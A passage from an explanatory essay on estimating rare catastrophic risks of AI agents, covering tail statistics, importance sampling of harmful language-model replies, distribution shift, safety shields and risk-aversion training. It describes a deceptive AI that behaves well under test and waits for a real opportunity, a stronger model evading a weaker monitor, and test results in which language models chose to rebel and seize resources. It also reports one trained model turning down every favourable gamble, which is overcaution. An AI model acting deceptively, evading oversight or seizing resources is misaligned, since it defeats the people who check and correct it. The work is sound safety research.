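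The agent also has to be much safer than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a risk of exactly one in a million gets through three million trials without a catastrophe only 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, its risk must be about one in 60 million.

The result is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises using it as an estimate, partly because the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose a designer tests for ten kinds of catastrophe separately, with 3,000 clean trials for each. Adding the ten bounds gives 0.01. But if the ten risks added up to more than 0.001, the chance of all ten tests coming out clean would be below 5%, so the designer can claim an upper bound of 0.001 on the total.

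### Extrapolating from moderate losses

If harm comes in degrees, the moderate losses may indicate how quickly the tail falls off. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, offers a way to extrapolate:

1. Run the agent many times and choose a high threshold *u*, such as the loss that 5% of runs exceed.
2. For each of those runs, calculate the excess of the loss over *u*.
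3. Fit a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the excesses. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and gives an excess above *y* the probability (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).
4. Calculate CVaR from the fitted curve.

The third step relies on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this curve. The formula for the last step, when ξ is below 1 and not zero, is

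$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{\Pr(Z>u)}{1-\alpha}$$

Here *s* is the share of runs above the threshold divided by the share in the tail of interest. Suppose 500 of 10,000 runs have a loss above 100, and the fitted scale is 50. The designer wants the average loss in the worst one in 10,000 cases, a tail that contains about one of the runs. Then *s* is 500, and the answer depends heavily on the shape:

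| Shape ξ | CVaR at α = 0.9999 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 930 |
| 0.4 | 2,480 |
| 0.6 | 8,690 |
| 0.9 | 149,000 |

If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit, and if it is zero, the tail falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, doubling a large loss divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2^(1/ξ). CVaR becomes infinite at ξ = 1 because each doubling then only halves the probability. Losses between 2,000 and 4,000 add as much to the average as losses between 1,000 and 2,000, and each later doubling adds the same amount again.

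A low threshold gives the designer plenty of excesses to fit, but many of them come from ordinary runs, where the theorem may not hold yet, and this biases the result. A high threshold reduces the bias but leaves fewer excesses, which increases the noise. With a true ξ of 0.4, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.06 with 500 excesses and 0.2 with 50. In the second case, values from 0.2 to 0.6 are all within one standard error, and CVaR in the table differs ninefold across that range.

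### A test on financial hedging

Pérez Mendoza and Godin use this estimate to train neural networks. Their program tries 20 thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles and tests how well the curve fits above each. If no threshold is acceptable, it uses the ordinary CVaR of the sample instead.

The method calculates the shape from the mean and variance of the excesses, which works only if ξ is below 0.5, because the variance is otherwise infinite. If the true shape in the example were 0.6, the estimated shape would approach 0.5 as the data grew, and the estimated CVaR would settle at about 5,600 instead of 8,690. The method therefore underestimates the risk when tails are very heavy.

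In a controlled test, the losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.4, and the agent controlled two numbers that determined the distribution's scale. The best choice was (2, −1), and the agent reached (1.99, −0.99) after 100 steps, starting from (4, −3) and using 2,000 simulated losses per step. Training on ordinary CVaR followed a similar path, so the test confirms that the method can find a known answer but gives no reason to prefer it to ordinary CVaR. The test was also easy, because the losses had exactly the shape that the method assumes.

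In the second, harder experiment, an agent traded a share to offset the cost of an option that pays out if the share price, initially 100, is above 140 after 63 trading days. The price occasionally jumped, usually upwards. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one network on ordinary CVaR at α = 0.999 and another on the extreme value estimate, then tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest payouts.

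| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths appeared at every training size from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. But the extreme paths are those with the largest payout before any hedging, and these may not be the paths where each agent does worst. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison of four training runs per method, both methods ended with about the same CVaR, which is the quantity a guard would limit.

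### Catastrophes with a different cause

The jumps in the hedging experiment came at an average rate of one in ten years, so about one path in 40 contained a jump. The agent trained on at least 50,000 paths, more than a thousand of which contained jumps. The extreme losses were mostly larger versions of losses already in its training data, and extrapolation is reasonable in such cases.

Extrapolating from moderate losses can fail badly if the catastrophe has a different cause. Suppose a robot's ordinary damage follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 unit, but in one run in 10,000 a software fault causes 1,000 units. A designer who tests the robot 3,000 times has a 74% chance of never seeing the fault. The fitted curve then gives a CVaR of about 10 at α = 0.9999, but the true value is 1,000. The theorem still holds, but only for thresholds above nearly all the ordinary damage,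 where the designer has no data. A good fit to the moderate losses can't rule out such a fault, so the designer needs some independent reason to think that a catastrophe would have the same cause as those losses.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Language models allow a different approach, because the designer can calculate the exact probability of any reply. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from a distribution it computes. It can therefore refuse the same question thousands of times and then give a harmful answer.

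In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When 10,000 replies to each question were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To avoid drawing 10,000 replies every time, they use *importance sampling*. The designer draws replies from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then gives each harmful reply a weight to correct for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of reply *x* under the original model, *q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* replies is

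$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives harmful replies with probability 0.0001, and the altered model makes each of them 1,000 times as likely. About 50 of 500 replies sampled from the altered model are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001 to correct for the increased likelihood, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones.

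The estimate is right on average, but it can be too low in nearly every run. Suppose half of the harm comes from one reply, which has a probability of 0.00005 under the original model but only 0.000001 under the altered one. In most runs of 500 draws, that reply never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In about one run in 2,000, the reply appears with a weight of 50, and the estimate jumps to about 0.1.

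High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. An importance sampling estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. No similar rule limits how far it can fall below the true probability. A designer can therefore reject an agent with some confidence if the estimate is high, but needs further evidence to approve one.

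Angell and colleagues build the altered model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusal. They can keep it close to the original by blending the two models' predictions or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. With 500 samples they estimate probabilities of around 0.0001, and they compare their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per question. This check is weak at that probability because the direct samples contain only one harmful reply on average, and seeing one is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. They also left out questions for which direct sampling found no harm. The lowest nonzero estimate they report is 5 × 10⁻¹², for one question to the model Phi-4, and checking it directly would take hundreds of billions of replies.

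Another model judges which replies are harmful, and sampling can't correct its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would give a perfectly safe model an estimated risk of 0.0001.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate much smaller probabilities by training the altered model to make the event more likely. They monitor how uneven the importance weights become during training. Uneven weights are a serious problem in long replies, because small differences between the two models compound from token to token.

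The tests covered more than 300 events with verifiable probabilities, such as the appearance of particular tokens, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. The probabilities went down to one in a billion. Once the altered model was trained, each estimate needed only 128 samples. For events below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ might therefore mean a true probability above 10⁻⁷, so a designer should leave a margin of at least a factor of 16.

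*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training an altered model. It samples only from the original model but regularly shifts effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the event.

### Working up through milder failures

The designer of a product built on someone else's model may see only its replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate tail risks under this restriction with a method called RareTrap. The harm they study is waste: replies that run to thousands of tokens or repeat themselves endlessly. The randomness comes from the prompts. The program draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small *surrogate* model. It then works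 upwards in severity:

1. It sends 1,000 random prompts and ranks the replies by severity.
2. It keeps the worst 100. The mildest of these sets a threshold that about 10% of random prompts reach.
3. It makes small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts and keeps only changes whose replies still reach the threshold, until it has 1,000 prompts again.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target, then multiplies the shares together.

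For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the last set reached the target of 6,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 0.000233. It took 3,700 replies. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such failure. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the highest effort tested, the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.013.

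The results also include a case where a fitted tail would mislead. With Nemotron-Nano-9B, about 10% of prompts led to replies of at least 637 tokens, 1% to at least 1,267, and 0.93% to at least 20,000. Almost every reply that reached 1,267 tokens went on to at least 20,000, but a curve fitted to the shorter replies would put the chance of that length near zero. RareTrap still found the very long replies because it uses milder failures only to locate severe ones, then counts the severe ones directly. If a catastrophe has no milder version, RareTrap has no such failures to guide its search.

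*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the same stepwise idea to the internal activity of small models with one, two or four layers, to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. Some earlier methods search for inputs that trigger the event and return zero when they find none, and an estimate of zero would pass any limit. Another earlier method tends to overestimate. The new method did better than the overestimating one on the one-layer and four-layer models when errors in both directions counted about equally, but the overestimating method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Penalizing underestimates more heavily seems more appropriate for guarding against catastrophe, as long as the agent has other plans to fall back on.

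### From a prompt to a deployment

These probabilities refer to quite different things:

| Study | Smallest probability | Check | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | About 10⁻⁴, with lower figures unchecked | 10,000 direct samples per question | Replies to one harmful question |
| Yang and colleagues | 10⁻⁹ | Independently estimated reference values | Outputs for one fixed prompt |
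| Parulekar and Liu | 10⁻⁹ | Reference values for each token | Inputs from a specified distribution |
| Eshra and colleagues | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | Direct sampling in four configurations | Artificial 40-token prompts |

None of these estimates is the probability that a deployed agent causes a catastrophe. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only within the range their direct samples cover, and say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in use. Replacing one surrogate with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

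The wording of a prompt matters as much. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite the harmful questions in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewrite raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful reply from 0.0002 to 0.45.

Even a perfect estimate for each tested prompt can therefore give a very wrong overall risk. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a 10% chance of a catastrophic reply, and every other prompt has a chance of one in a billion. The average risk is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the dangerous prompts. A designer who measures 1,000 random prompts without error has a 90% chance of missing every dangerous one and reporting a risk of one in a billion. The rule of three also applies to prompts, so 1,000 safe ones show only that dangerous prompts make up less than about 0.3% of the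 total.

Angell and colleagues tried to predict the worst case among unseen prompts. They estimated the risk of each prompt in a sample of 30% of the rewrites, then used the distribution of those risks to predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include a prompt above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but both groups contained rewrites of the same 309 questions, and real users' prompts could differ much more from the sample.

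For now, the methods seem most useful for comparing versions of a model on the same prompts and for finding failures that ordinary tests miss. They can estimate probabilities of one in a billion for precisely defined events in small models, but none of these studies has checked an estimate nearly that low for harmful behaviour in a large model under realistic use.

### Estimating risk without a failing input

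All of these methods need to produce the failure, or at least a precursor. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of failure from the network's structure instead. The main worry is a deceptive AI that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and waits for a real opportunity. Such an AI would probably sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, so it would have some probability of acting catastrophically even on test inputs. That probability may be far too small to detect by sampling, but the mechanism behind it might be visible inside the network.

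The proposal assumes a *catastrophe detector* *C*, which examines an action and flags it if it would cause large-scale harm. For a model *M* and a distribution *D* of inputs, the aim is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

Suppose the detector flags an action only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which we can calculate without finding an input that activates all 20. This estimate depends entirely on the independence assumption. If one input in a million activates all 20 features, the probability is at least 10⁻⁶.

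One version of the method approximates the activity in each layer with a normal distribution and uses it to calculate the distribution in the next layer, continuing to the detector's output. The Alignment Research Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each value. In its example, one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function, and the next recalculates it and checks whether the answers agree. The answers always agree, but the method treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

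Nobody knows how to build the detector either. The default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine each action. It would have extra time, and it could question the stronger model and flag anything it doesn't understand. A low detection rate would be tolerable, since even a few flagged actions could distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. But if the stronger model can identify harmful actions that the detector can never recognise, it can take those and its estimated risk will be zero. False alarms are also a problem if they are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes.

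The estimates don't have to be precise, because their main purpose is to detect deliberate harm. Catastrophic actions are usually complicated, so a model is far more likely to take one on purpose than by accident. It may be enough to find that the model would deliberately take such an action under some conditions. Testers can't find this out if the model would act only after a particular future input that they can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

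In the first experiments, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods that extrapolate from internal activity with importance sampling over inputs. The extrapolation methods beat direct sampling but did worse than importance sampling. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. It is investigating a conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling.

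The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a longer-term plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. Training could then favour models whose risk the estimator underestimates, so the estimator has to stay accurate even when models are trained against it.

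## How often limits are broken when conditions change

The tests in the previous section assume that people will use the agent under test conditions. An agent works *off-distribution* when conditions differ from those in which its designers trained it or checked its guard. It may serve different people, run on different equipment or handle larger sums of money. A limit that held in training can then fail, and very small limits fail most easily.

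### Why small limits are fragile

*Total variation*, one of the distance measures compared earlier for robust limits, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. Here each distribution covers whole runs, including everything the agent does and everything that happens to it. If the distributions in training and in use are at most *d* apart, then for any catastrophe *E*

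$$\Pr_{\text{use}}(E)\ \le\ \Pr_{\text{training}}(E)+d$$

Suppose an agent carries out plan C, which has a catastrophe risk of 0.0001 in training, and *d* is 0.01. The risk in use can be as high as 0.0101, about a hundred times the risk in training. This happens if 1% of all runs change from harmless to catastrophic and nothing else changes. A stricter limit gives little protection, as with a path that the catastrophe model leaves out.

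The same shift hardly affects the agent's ordinary performance. Plan C's expected utility is 0.95, and since utility lies between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.01 can lower it by at most 0.01, to 0.94. The plan still meets the satisficer's threshold of 0.90, so a designer who only checks whether the agent does its job may notice nothing. The first altered run is a catastrophe, and there is a 50% chance that the first 69 runs include no altered ones.

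A change in conditions can break a limit on CVaR just as easily. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, plan C has a CVaR of 10.99 at α = 0.99 before the shift. After the shift, catastrophes make up all of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the CVaR rises to 1,000.

Small changes also add up over a run. If the probabilities at each step change by at most 0.0001 in total variation, the distributions over 100-step runs can differ by almost 0.01.

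A designer may be able to say more if the change in conditions is gradual. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound that grows with the size of the change:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\ \le\ p_0+L\,s$$

Here *p*₀ is the probability of a violation under the old conditions, *s* is the distance between the old and new conditions, and *L* is how sensitive safety is to a change in conditions. With *L* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.02, the bound rises by 0.01, as in the example above. The paper only sketches the proof, which assumes that the transition probabilities and the safety cost are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a change of size *s* in the conditions alters each by at most a fixed multiple of *s*.

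This assumption is weakest where a small change in conditions can turn a safe action into a catastrophe. Suppose a robot always stops one centimetre short of a stairwell, and a slightly smoother floor makes it slide two centimetres further. Its risk of falling jumps from 0 to 1, so *L* would have to be so large that the bound is useless. The designer also can't measure *L* without testing the agent under changed conditions.

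### Eight learners and their new patients

People with diabetes try to keep their blood glucose within a target range, here 70 to 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin can lower it dangerously, and too little lets it rise. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether constrained learners that keep one simulated patient safe can do the same for others.

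The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and the simulated patient does not always follow the advice. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the nine groups on a single patient in one-day episodes. They then tested the policies on nine unseen patients in seven-day episodes. The new patients differed in traits the agent could not observe, such as how strongly they responded to insulin.

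The table shows the average share of time in the target range for eight constrained learners, including CPO and several multiplier methods.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
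| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Seven of the algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points, which means two to three more hours a day outside the range. PCPO did slightly better on new patients, but it had already failed in training.

Kwon and colleagues also calculated a risk index that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose. Their example safety requirements are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. On average, the seven algorithms met both requirements with the training patient but neither with the unseen patients, for whom their risk index was between 5.7 and 6.6.

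Training on one patient per group makes this a severe test, and training on many would probably narrow the gap. Time in range is also an average, so one very dangerous hour barely affects it. Still, the study shows that a learner can meet its safety requirements in training and then violate them after a fairly ordinary change, even when the harm is common enough to learn from.

### A shield that forecasts each action

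A *shield* is a separate program that checks an agent's actions while it runs and blocks or discourages those that look unsafe. Because it works after training, it can respond to the patient in front of it. Kwon and colleagues' shield makes each decision in four steps:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most promising and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. A learned model forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair, up to two hours ahead.
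3. The shield lowers the probability of any pair whose forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or comes too close to 180.
4. The policy chooses using the adjusted probabilities.

The model adapts to a new patient without retraining by fitting a weighted mixture of typical glucose patterns to recent readings. If glucose is below 60, a fixed emergency rule has the shield give carbohydrates and block insulin. Between 60 and 80, a range that includes the clinical limit of 70, the patient depends on the original policy. The shield does not use its forecasts in this range because small errors there made it overreact.

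The shield usually helped. The table shows the change in time in range, in percentage points, across the eight algorithms.

| Condition | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | +4.5 | −0.2 | +8.1 |
| Type 2, pump | +7.8 | +2.0 | +14.2 |
| Type 2, no pump | +4.4 | +0.7 | +11.8 |

For type 2 patients with a pump, the shield raised CPO's time in range to 95%. But averages don't show how many failures remained. Of 24 combinations of algorithm and condition, two met both safety requirements without the shield and 14 did with it, so 10 still failed at least one requirement.

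The shield slightly reduced time in range for CUP and PCPO in type 1 diabetes. This kind of shield can only reweight the actions a policy proposes, so it can do little to improve a bad policy. PCPO's time in range stayed at or below 45% in all three conditions. Among type 2 patients without a pump, the shield increased time in range under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag but also made glucose noticeably more variable.

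Kwon and colleagues compared the forecasting shield with a simpler one that follows fixed rules without forecasting. The simpler shield often made matters worse, because a large insulin correction led to low glucose, which led to extra food and then another correction. It did better than the forecasting shield only when the underlying policy was poor.

### The shield depends on its forecasts

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee against low glucose. Suppose the shield permits only actions whose forecast glucose stays at 80 mg/dL or above. If the model has a probability of at least 1 − η of never overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the forecast period, the patient's glucose stays at 70 mg/dL or above with probability at least 1 − η.

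This replaces a question about the agent with one about the forecasting model. If a designer measures η as 0.0001 for one group of patients and the distribution of forecast errors shifts by 0.01 for another, η can rise to 0.0101 for the second group. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts, and a patient would most need protection in such conditions.

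The shield's own search can also cause selection error if the forecasts are reliable only on average. Suppose ten candidate actions are all unsafe, and each forecast has an independent 1% chance of being too high by more than the margin. At least one of the actions then passes 9.6% of the time.

A shield can widen its margin when its forecasts get worse. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does this with *conformal prediction*, which sets the margin from recent forecast errors. With a failure setting of 2%, the margin should cover about 98% of errors.

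One study tested simulated robots that had to reach targets, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without entering unsafe areas. Settings for properties such as gravity and friction ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The tests under changed conditions used settings from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. Combining the shield with a training penalty for unsafe actions balanced reward and safety well, while results for several standard learners varied widely. The robots came close enough to danger to trigger the shield's full check in 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task.

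The theorem behind this shield allows far more risk than a guard against catastrophe could. If forecast errors exceed the margin in at most 2% of steps, and the shield finds no acceptable action in a share *q* of steps, then the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$0.02+0.98\,q$$

Even with *q* = 0, this permits an average of 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. If *q* is 0.05, it permits 69.

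Lowering the failure setting requires more data from the new conditions. After *n* errors, the chance that the next one is larger than all of them is about 1/(*n* + 1). A margin that fails only once in 10,000 steps therefore needs about 10,000 earlier errors from the same conditions, and the agent has to collect them while it is less well protected. In these experiments, the agent collected errors during the first 100 steps of each episode, and the shield applied no conformal margin during those steps. The paper lists false confidence as the main risk of the approach, since people may trust the guarantee where its assumptions fail.

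Tomashevskiy's shield is designed to act before conditions change. It forecasts how far they will move and tightens its safety threshold if the forecast change is larger than those the agent has recovered from in the past. In tests, a simulated car merged into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching. Without a safety mechanism, the car collided or came dangerously close to another vehicle in 6.9% of the 1,000 steps after a switch. The rate was 5.1% with the shield and 4.4% with both the shield and a training penalty.

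The traffic switched at half of all steps, so each period of 1,000 steps contained hundreds of further switches, and these figures are weak evidence of how well the car recovers from a single switch. Two of the results are also inconsistent. With the shield alone, the average rate over these 1,000-step periods was 5.1%, but the reported rate for the worst 1,000 steps was 3.4%, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The results for the penalty alone have the same problem, at 5.6% and 4.2%. The paper reports no measure of how well the car drove otherwise, so a reader can't tell whether the added safety made its driving worse in other ways.

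### From small gambles to astronomical ones

The stakes can change as well as the surroundings. Some researchers want to make AI agents *risk-averse in resources*, so that each extra dollar or computer matters less to them than the last. An agent with harmful goals might then accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on seizing much more. In practice, designers can train this attitude only on small gambles, so it has to carry over to enormous ones.

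The target in these experiments is a utility of −*e*^(−0.01*x*) for a gain of *x* dollars. An agent with this utility would take a certain 40 dollars over a coin toss for 100, but would take a 75% chance of 600 dollars over a certain 5. It ranks gambles by the entropic risk defined earlier, with λ = 0.01 and gains counted as negative losses. If a gamble pays an enormous prize with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the agent values it at

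$$-100\,\ln(1-p)\ \text{dollars}$$

A 50% chance of all the world's wealth is worth 69 dollars to this agent, and a 99% chance is worth 461. People could therefore cheaply offer the agent more than a takeover attempt is worth to it.

This is an attitude to risk rather than a chance constraint. It concerns the agent's risk of ending up with little, not other people's risk of harm. It also requires a safe alternative that offers enough and that the agent believes in. Without one, the agent would still take a small chance of a huge prize if it had nothing to lose by failing.

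Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained language models on gambles with prizes of up to 100 dollars. They then offered a choice between cooperating for a likely, smaller payment and rebelling for a less likely but astronomically large one, up to 98 orders of magnitude beyond the training range. Before training, Qwen3-8B cooperated in about 2% of cases. The rates afterwards depended on the method:

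| Training method | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some exactly tied options | About 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |

An abstract for the workshop version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods.

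This is a large effect for a test so different from training, but the best models still chose to rebel about a third of the time. An agent with an independent 30% chance of rebelling at each of ten such choices would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attitude is not yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. A separate model that scored written reasoning rated the risk-averse version higher 99.6% of the time, so the right attitude was much easier to recognise than to act on.

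### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote twelve versions of a first-person description of a risk-averse agent. They gave the description to a copy of the model and trained the original to match that copy on 960 open-ended questions about topics such as careers, insurance and research budgets. The training questions did not include menus of gambles like those in the test.

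The table shows how often each model made the risk-averse choice at astronomical stakes, out of 200 cases. The last two columns show results for two of Zhang and colleagues' methods on the same models.

| Model | Before | Character training, 12 versions | Imitation | Imitation with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 37.5–48.5% | 68.5% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0% | 65.7–88.4% | 63.3% | 57.5% |
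| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 14.5–32.0% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 38.0–96.5% | 33.5% | 86.5% |

The same training had very different effects on different models, so a designer can't assume that a method tested on one model will work on another. Small changes in wording also mattered. On Gemma-4-31B, the success rate ranged from 38% to 96.5% depending on the description.

Even the 96.5% is less reassuring than it looks, because the model seems to have learned to refuse gambles more than to weigh them. In a different test, where it could choose how much of a budget to put into a gamble, it answered without calculating and put in nothing every time. It also turned down every favourable gamble in a set designed to check for excessive caution, although the untrained model had accepted them all. This may do no harm in a test where refusing is the safe answer, but doing nothing can be unsafe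 in other situations.

The caution did not spread to gambles with human lives, where this model made the risk-averse choice 14.7% of the time both before and after training. The description limited caution to the model's own resources, so the designers may have wanted this result, but a guard against catastrophe has to cover harm to other people. Training also increased the preference for immediate reward in all four models, from 33% to an average of about 72% in Qwen3.8-27B.

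Models without this training can also change their attitude to risk as the stakes change. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes, 10 dollars, to roughly 15% at 10 million dollars. GPT 5.6 Sol went from neutral to about 8%, while two smaller open models stayed close to neutral throughout. A test at one scale therefore doesn't reveal a model's attitude at another. The three models that became more cautious were still far less cautious than the agent Zhang and colleagues aim for. At a 15% discount, a model would accept as little as 8.5 million dollars for certain instead of a coin toss with an expected value of 10 million, while the target agent would accept as little as 69 dollars.

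All these choices were hypothetical. The prompt gives the model an imaginary bank account and a set of options, and nothing depends on its answer. A capable agent with a real opportunity to seize resources might detect that its choice has real consequences.

### From frequent violations to rare ones

Violations were common in these studies. Seven learning algorithms for diabetes treatment left patients not seen in training outside the target range 22% to 26% of the time, the simulated car broke its safety rules in several percent of steps, and the most cautious language model took the risky option in 3.5% of cases. A limit on catastrophe might be hundreds or thousands of times lower than these rates.

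A change in a frequent harm does not determine the change in a rare one. Suppose new conditions raise the rate of a mild harm from 12% to 24%, roughly what happened to FOCOPS's time outside the range. The effect on a catastrophe with a probability of 0.01% depends on how the new conditions act:

| Effect of the new conditions | Mild harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Double every risk | 12% → 24% | 0.01% → 0.02% |
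| Move a normal distribution closer to both limits | 12% → 24% | 0.01% → 0.06% |
| Add a new cause of both in 12% of runs | 12% → 24% | 0.01% → about 12% |

All three produce the same data on mild harm. In the middle row, both harms are values of one normally distributed quantity, and the probability of the rarer event grows by a larger factor. An event with a probability of one in a million would become about nine times as likely. This row may be a reasonable guess for very low glucose, which has much the same causes as mildly low glucose, but it would be a poor one for an agent that behaves well until it gets a chance to do serious damage.

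The evidence is more useful for rejecting a guard than for approving one. If a learner breaks a limit on a frequent harm as soon as it is used on new patients, there is little reason to trust the same method to limit a rare harm, for which it has far less data. Tests under changed conditions can expose these failures with little effort, and they can show which of two shields works better under those conditions.

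Passing such a test proves much less. The reasoning behind the rule of three applies to conditions as well as prompts, so an agent that caused no catastrophe with nine randomly chosen patients could still, at 95% confidence, be dangerous for up to 28% of patients. Testing longer with the same nine patients would not lower that upper bound. The designer also has to draw the test conditions from those that people will encounter.
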